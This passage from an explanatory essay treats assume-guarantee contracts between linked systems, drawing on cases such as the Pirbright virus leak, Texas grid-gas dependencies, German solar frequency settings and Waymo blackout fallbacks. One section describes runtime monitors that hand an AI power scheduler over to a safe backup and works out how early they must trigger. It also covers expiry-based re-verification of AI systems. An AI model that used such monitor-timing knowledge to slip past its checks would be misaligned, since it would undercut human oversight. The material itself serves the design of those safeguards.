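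New rules didn't immediately solve the problem. Defra renewed Merial's licence on 6 November 2007 on condition that Merial and IAH agree how to share information. Within about two weeks, a faulty valve at Merial let live virus into the shared drains. This time the drainage and treatment system contained it, but the two organisations had not yet made the required agreement, and IAH said nobody had told it Merial was producing vaccine again. Merial got its licence back in February 2008, and the HSE took over inspection and enforcement that April. The Pirbright Institute, IAH's successor, reports that a court fined it £22,000 years later for breaching its licence in incidents that released no virus.

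Laboratories can also remove a dependency instead of enforcing conditions on it. IAH's large-animal building heat-treated its liquid waste before discharge and didn't use the shared plant. Spratt advised that facilities whose amounts of virus and procedures differ this much should avoid sharing any part that safety depends on.

### How the domains compare

The table compares laboratories, supply chains and markets with the electricity grids discussed earlier.

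| Domain | How complete can the interface be? | Do the neighbours adapt? | Who can enforce a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | almost complete, because people can inspect the walls, pipes and air system | equipment doesn't, but staff and contractors may | the site's owner, and a regulator that can stop the work |
| Electricity grid | the physical connections are known, but protection settings and responses to prices are often missing | equipment mostly follows fixed settings, while owners respond to prices | the grid operator and the regulator |
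| Supply chain | direct partners see orders and deliveries, but not forecasting rules or distant suppliers | yes, by changing forecasts, stocks and orders | mostly direct partners, through supply agreements |
| Market | prices and orders are visible, but intentions aren't, and new traders can join | yes, often within seconds, and sometimes in response to the promise itself | exchanges and regulators, which can limit trades but can't guarantee willing buyers |

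Laboratories are the best candidates for contracts between separately verified domains. At Pirbright, the HSE's investigators needed only four weeks to find the cracked pipes, the unsealed manholes and a probable route for the virus. Someone comparing the two organisations' promises and inspecting what lay between them could have found the pipe defects before the outbreak, but no one with the authority to act was responsible for doing so.

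In a supply chain, missing information is often commercially sensitive. A shared sales feed reveals less than a full description of a firm's planning system, and it removes much of the amplification in Chen and colleagues' model. A pharmacy may be able to enforce an agreement with its wholesaler, but it usually has none with the factory's suppliers, whose delays can still affect it. Agreements can also change firms' incentives. For example, a charge for cancelled orders gives shops a reason not to inflate orders during a shortage.

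Markets are the hardest case because better information doesn't remove the problem. If the seller in 2010 had published its program in advance, other traders could have sold first and bought back later at a lower price. An exchange can still enforce limits that hold whatever traders intend, such as a halt after a sharp fall, but a halt can't guarantee that there will be buyers when trading resumes.

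## Keeping assumptions true in operation

A neighbour bound by an agreement may still be unable to keep its promise if gas or buyers run out. Engineers can sometimes build equipment that keeps the assumption true anyway, or keeps it true long enough for someone to react.

The grid and the gas network need such equipment in the cold spell that raises the grid's gain to 1.5:

- Grid: *x*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 1.5*y*ₙ + 2
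- Gas network: *y*ₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.8*x*ₙ + 3

The product of the gains is 1.2, so no finite limits support each other. Suppose the gas company builds a store that opens when power runs short and replaces half of the gas lost through slow compressors. The gas network's gain falls to 0.4 and the product to 0.6, and the tightest limits are

*X* = (2 + 1.5 × 3)/(1 − 0.6) = 16.25 and *Y* = (3 + 0.4 × 2)/(1 − 0.6) = 9.5.

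The electricity shortfall can still exceed the 10 percent limit that the engineers originally wanted. To prevent that, the gas network's gain would have to be at most 0.23, so the store would have to replace about 70 percent of the lost gas.

At the limits, the store supplies 0.4 × 16.25 = 6.5 percent of normal gas demand every hour. To last 48 hours, it has to hold just over three hours of normal demand. If it runs out while the cold continues, the gain returns to 0.8, and the bound on *x* passes 50 percent in the sixth hour and 100 percent in the twelfth. The gas network can therefore guarantee these limits only while the store lasts, and its contract has to state how long that is.

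### What stored fuel costs in Texas

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, pays power plants to keep reserve fuel for extreme cold. For the winter of 2025–26, ERCOT's *Firm Fuel Supply Service Procurement Summary* (2025) lists 32 generating units totaling 4,250 megawatts, at a projected cost of $52.1 million. If all of them ran once for 48 hours, the cost would be about $255 per megawatt-hour, excluding replacement fuel. All but one of the units store oil, so they can run without the gas network.

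In February 2021, generation outages in Texas averaged 34,000 megawatts for more than two days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). The units with reserve fuel could replace about an eighth of that. Stored fuel also doesn't help a plant whose equipment has frozen.

For the current winter, ERCOT's *Firm Fuel Supply Service Request for Proposals* (2026) requires enough fuel for 48 hours. It caps the price at $17,083 per megawatt for fuel stored at the plant, but at $2,183 for gas contracted from off-site storage. That gas must travel through pipelines, which may need power. The storage facility and the pipelines must both have the legal status of critical gas facilities.

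Each plant has to demonstrate its output in a 60-minute run. An hour's run doesn't show that the fuel will last two days, but ERCOT staff can visit the site to check the tanks and fuel flow records.

Batteries have also helped. In January 2025, they supplied 3,800 megawatts to the Texas grid at peak times, Utility Dive reports. NERC found that operators across the eastern United States and Texas cut off no customers that month, although 71,022 megawatts of generation was unavailable. In 2021, they cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand with 61,305 megawatts of generation unavailable. But the 2025 generation outages were spread over a much larger area, so better preparation accounts for only part of the difference.

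### Islanding, rate limits and trading halts

*Islanding* means disconnecting part of a network so that it runs on its own supply. If every compressor in the example ran on an engine fuelled from the pipeline, the gas network's gain would be zero. Then *y* would stay within 3 and *x* within 6.5 even in the cold spell, with no store to run out. However, the engines would use some of the gas, and a compressor with no grid connection would stop if its engine broke.

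A rate limit gives operators time to respond. If *y* is 5 and can rise by at most 2 points an hour, it takes at least an hour and a half to pass 8. Someone has to notice the rise and act within that time.

A trading halt works like islanding. It stops one trader's sales from setting off another's, as they did in the flash crash of 2010, but nobody can sell during the halt. A seller who urgently needs cash has no substitute for a market, unlike a hospital, which can run on its own generator for a day.

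### How early a monitor must act

Runtime monitors are useful only if they leave enough time for a response. The backup design that Ammann describes is a form of the *simplex architecture*, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces to the testing of new controllers on safety-critical systems. A monitor triggers the switch from a capable but unproven main controller to a simple, safe backup. The backup only has to keep the system safe, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it needn't do the main controller's whole job.

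Suppose an AI schedules the power plants during the cold spell, with no gas store available. The backup schedule burns oil in enough plants to bring the grid's gain back to 0.5. Meter readings take an hour to arrive, and the oil-fired plants take another hour to start. If the monitor sees the readings for hour *n* and leaves the AI in control, the backup can't take effect before hour *n* + 3. The high gain therefore still applies in hour *n* + 2:

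*x*ₙ₊₂ ≤ 1.5(0.8*x*ₙ + 3) + 2 = 1.2*x*ₙ + 6.5.

To keep this within 10, the monitor has to switch as soon as it measures *x* above 2.9. An alarm set at 10, or even at 6, would come too late.

A slower backup leaves the AI much less freedom. If the oil-fired plants take two hours to start, the monitor has to switch whenever *y* exceeds 0.6, so the AI would hardly ever be in control. If they take three hours, no reading is low enough to let the AI run.

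Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this limit for mobile robots. The main controller may run only where the backup can provably recover, so they give the robot several backups and compute the region from which it can safely recover under current conditions. Switching between backups enlarges this region. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when its main controller had learned by imitation.

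The monitor and the backup also have to work when the main controller fails. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that separating them on a diagram doesn't make them independent, and recommends checking for shared sensors, power, processors and timing. For example, if the AI and the monitor share a faulty meter that reports *x* as 2 when it is 7, both will have the wrong value.

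An intervention can also invalidate a proof elsewhere. Takayama and colleagues point out that when a safety filter overrides individual commands, it changes how the equipment responds, and the planner's proof may depend on that response. In their energy store, a governor instead adjusts the controller's target without changing the controller.

### Contracts for degraded and emergency operation

A saturated contract places no requirements on a component once its assumption fails, so the networks need other contracts for those periods. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) allows a component to have several pairs of assumptions and promises. The table lists three levels of contract for the grid and the gas network, combined by conjunction.

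| Level | Grid assumes | Grid promises | Gas network assumes | Gas network promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | no cold spell, *y* ≤ 8 | *x* ≤ 6 | *x* ≤ 6 | *y* ≤ 8 |
| Degraded | *y* ≤ 10 | *x* ≤ 17 | *x* ≤ 17, store open and not empty | *y* ≤ 10 |
| Emergency | nothing about gas | power for listed compressors, from plants that need no gas | nothing about power | gas for listed power plants for 48 hours, from a store that needs no power |

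The degraded limits are compatible because 1.5 × 10 + 2 = 17 and 0.4 × 17 + 3 = 9.8, which is below 10. At the emergency level, neither network relies on the other, so one can restart even if the other is down.

The contracts must also cover the change from one level to another. Suppose the cold spell begins when *x* is 6 and *y* is 8. In the first hour, *x* can rise to 14. If the store opens in the second hour, both shortfalls stay within the degraded limits. If it opens an hour later, *y* can reach 14.2 and exceed the limits.

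The return to normal also needs care. Suppose the cold spell ends when *x* is 17 and *y* is 10. If the gas company closes the store at once, *y* can rise to 16.6 in the next hour. If it keeps the store open, both networks are back within their normal limits in the third hour, and the company can then close the store safely.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes contracts that weaken in proportion to the breach instead of in fixed levels. A bound with a gain already does this, but such a bound fails where equipment disconnects at a threshold, because a small breach can have a large effect there.

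A computer can help choose weaker contracts, though there may be no single best choice. In an example from *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), a system can meet its guarantees if at least one of two signals is always on, or if the first signal keeps coming on. The paper uses GR(1), a restricted temporal logic that can't express "one assumption or the other". The nearest assumption it can express, that at least one signal keeps coming on, is too weak, so the guarantees would have to be weakened too. Someone has to decide which of the two original assumptions the neighbour is more likely to satisfy.

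### When many fallbacks act at once

German rules from 2005 and 2006 required small generators, including rooftop solar systems, to switch off immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. High frequency means a surplus of power, so a single system that switches off helps slightly. Döring, a consultant at Ecofys, explains that there was very little solar power at the time.

Solar power then grew until switching off all the systems with this setting at once would have been like losing 9 to 13 large power plants, according to *Grid-related ancillary services* by the German economy ministry (BMWi). The European reserve could make up for a loss of only 3 gigawatts, equal to 300,000 rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts each. No owner could have found the problem by testing one system, and the danger grew as new systems were added, without a change to any existing one.

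In 2012 the government ordered owners and grid companies to change the settings. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that the work fell behind schedule because it involved so many parties. The new rules require systems to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. Power plants in Iberia and data centres in Virginia have since disconnected in large numbers to protect themselves, which poses the same danger.

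Several fallbacks can also need the same help at once. When a blackout hit San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as designed, and sometimes requested confirmation before driving on. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the requests caused a backlog and that the delays added to the congestion. A comment published by Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone may have had to free them in a particular order.

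Waiting for an answer is a reasonable fallback for one car, provided the answer comes quickly. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute, but 90 arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five minutes. The car's contract assumes a short wait, but the wait depends on how many other cars are using the same fallback.

In Texas in 2021, the grid operator's fallback of cutting off customers also cut power to gas facilities. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) says the exact effect of these cuts is unknown because the storm was causing outages at the same time. According to *Order RD24-1 Issued*, the standards body NERC later proposed that transmission operators identify the most important gas facilities and prioritize them in their emergency plans.

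Engineers can look for such problems by composing the emergency contracts as well as the normal ones. They need to add up everything that could switch at the same threshold and everyone who would call on the same reserve.

### Who answers for the joint proof

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Safety cases became more common after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. The inquiry into the disaster recommended updating them regularly and after any major change of circumstances.

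McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, divide a safety case to match the contracts. Each component gets a module with the evidence that it meets its contract, and each link gets a separate module showing that one party's promise covers another's assumption. Both authors work for DNV, which certifies ships and other equipment. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) divides risk assessment the same way, so that reviewers can judge the evidence for each promise directly.

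The grid and gas companies can write the modules about their own networks. Someone responsible for both networks, such as a regulator or a joint operator, needs to write the modules about the links between them. The dependencies in McGeorge and Glomsrud's example form a chain, but two networks that rely on each other need one more module to establish the delay and the safe start that circular reasoning requires.

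When something fails, the records should show which component broke its guarantee first. Damera and colleagues count a failure against a component only if its assumption held at every reading up to and including the one that shows the failure. This rule holds the grid responsible for a blackout on Monday even if a gas shortage follows on Tuesday, whereas a whole-history contract would excuse it. In their robot, if the controller turns too fast and the person detector then fails, the controller is responsible because it broke the detector's assumption.

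This requires frequent readings. If the meters record once an hour and both networks fail within the same hour, nobody can tell which failed first. Damera and colleagues settle ties by a fixed order, which gives an answer but doesn't show what caused the failure. *Automatic Generation of Hierarchical Contracts for Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses a simpler rule that treats any component that violates its own contract as faulty. But it gives every component the same assumption about the outside world, which doesn't suit networks that each assume something about the other.

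A pair of connected networks sometimes fails even though both meet their guarantees. In that case the joint proof was wrong or the interface omitted something, and whoever certified the connection is responsible.

### Upgrades and renewed checks

If a new contract refines the old one, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less, the owner can upgrade without asking the neighbours to redo their proofs. McGeorge and Glomsrud use this by arranging their modules so that the argument for the whole system relies on a stated assumption, not on a particular supplier's component. If the supplier changes, only the new component and its link need fresh evidence.

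Some changes require much more work than others:

| Change | What needs checking again |
|---|---|
| The grid adds batteries and now promises *x* ≤ 4 while *y* ≤ 12 | the grid's own proof |
| The grid can promise only *x* ≤ 7 | the link to the gas network as well, which fails because *y* could reach 8.6 |
| The grid gets a new AI scheduler under the same contract | the grid's own proof, and any failure rates measured with the old scheduler |
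| A water network connects to both | the gains of all three networks together |
| Traders start to withhold gas when power is short | the interface, and every proof that relied on it |

Damera and colleagues tested changes of this kind on 288 of their ready-made robot controllers, 24 of which were safe with the original neighbours. The same 24 remained safe when the researchers made the person detector's reports more recent, but none did when they allowed a larger error in the robot's position at rest.

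Software can find the parts of a safety case that a change affects. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) extends one such method to families of products and uses the proof assistant Lean to check that the extension is correct. ARIA's 2026 thesis calls for proof databases that check new facts without rechecking everything else. Neither approach accounts for unrecorded changes, such as a new habit among traders. An expiry date offers some protection against such changes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a proposal to run an AI for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

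### Proofs that keep the design private

Whoever certifies a connection can check from the contracts alone whether they fit together, but also needs evidence that each network meets its own contract. That evidence usually comes from a detailed model, which the network's owner may not want competitors or attackers to see.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, use such proofs to show that a secret system meets a public specification. A gas company could use the method as follows:

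1. It publishes a *commitment*, a short code that hides the model but that the company can't later match to a different model.
2. It publishes the contract and a *ranking function*, which gives a number to every conceivable state. To violate the contract, the system would have to take certain steps endlessly. The number must fall at each of those steps and never rise in between, so they can't go on forever.
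3. Anyone can work out which steps would break this rule. The company proves in zero knowledge that its hidden model contains none of them.

The first version of the method could verify systems with about 4,000 states within two hours. A second version, for systems described by linear rules, reached about two million. Contracts make these limits less restrictive, because each owner has to verify only its own component. But the method covers only discrete states, and a gas network's pressures and flows vary continuously.

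The published parts can also reveal too much. Berrang and colleagues warn that a detailed specification or ranking function might let someone reconstruct the system, and they leave preventing this as an open problem. The time needed to produce the certificate may also reveal information.

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) does something similar for chip designs, although its proofs reveal how many logic gates the circuit has. Memory use remains an obstacle. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), an existing method for hiding logical proofs needs memory in proportion to the size of the fully written-out proof, which can be much larger than the original form.

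A commitment ties the proof to a model, but not to the physical pipes and compressors. For AI systems, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that people can trust has not been tampered with. For a gas store, someone has to inspect the site, as ERCOT's inspectors do with fuel tanks. According to ARIA's thesis, people who act on a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in front of them, and sometimes need to check this without seeing sensitive information. It lists both as problems that need further work.
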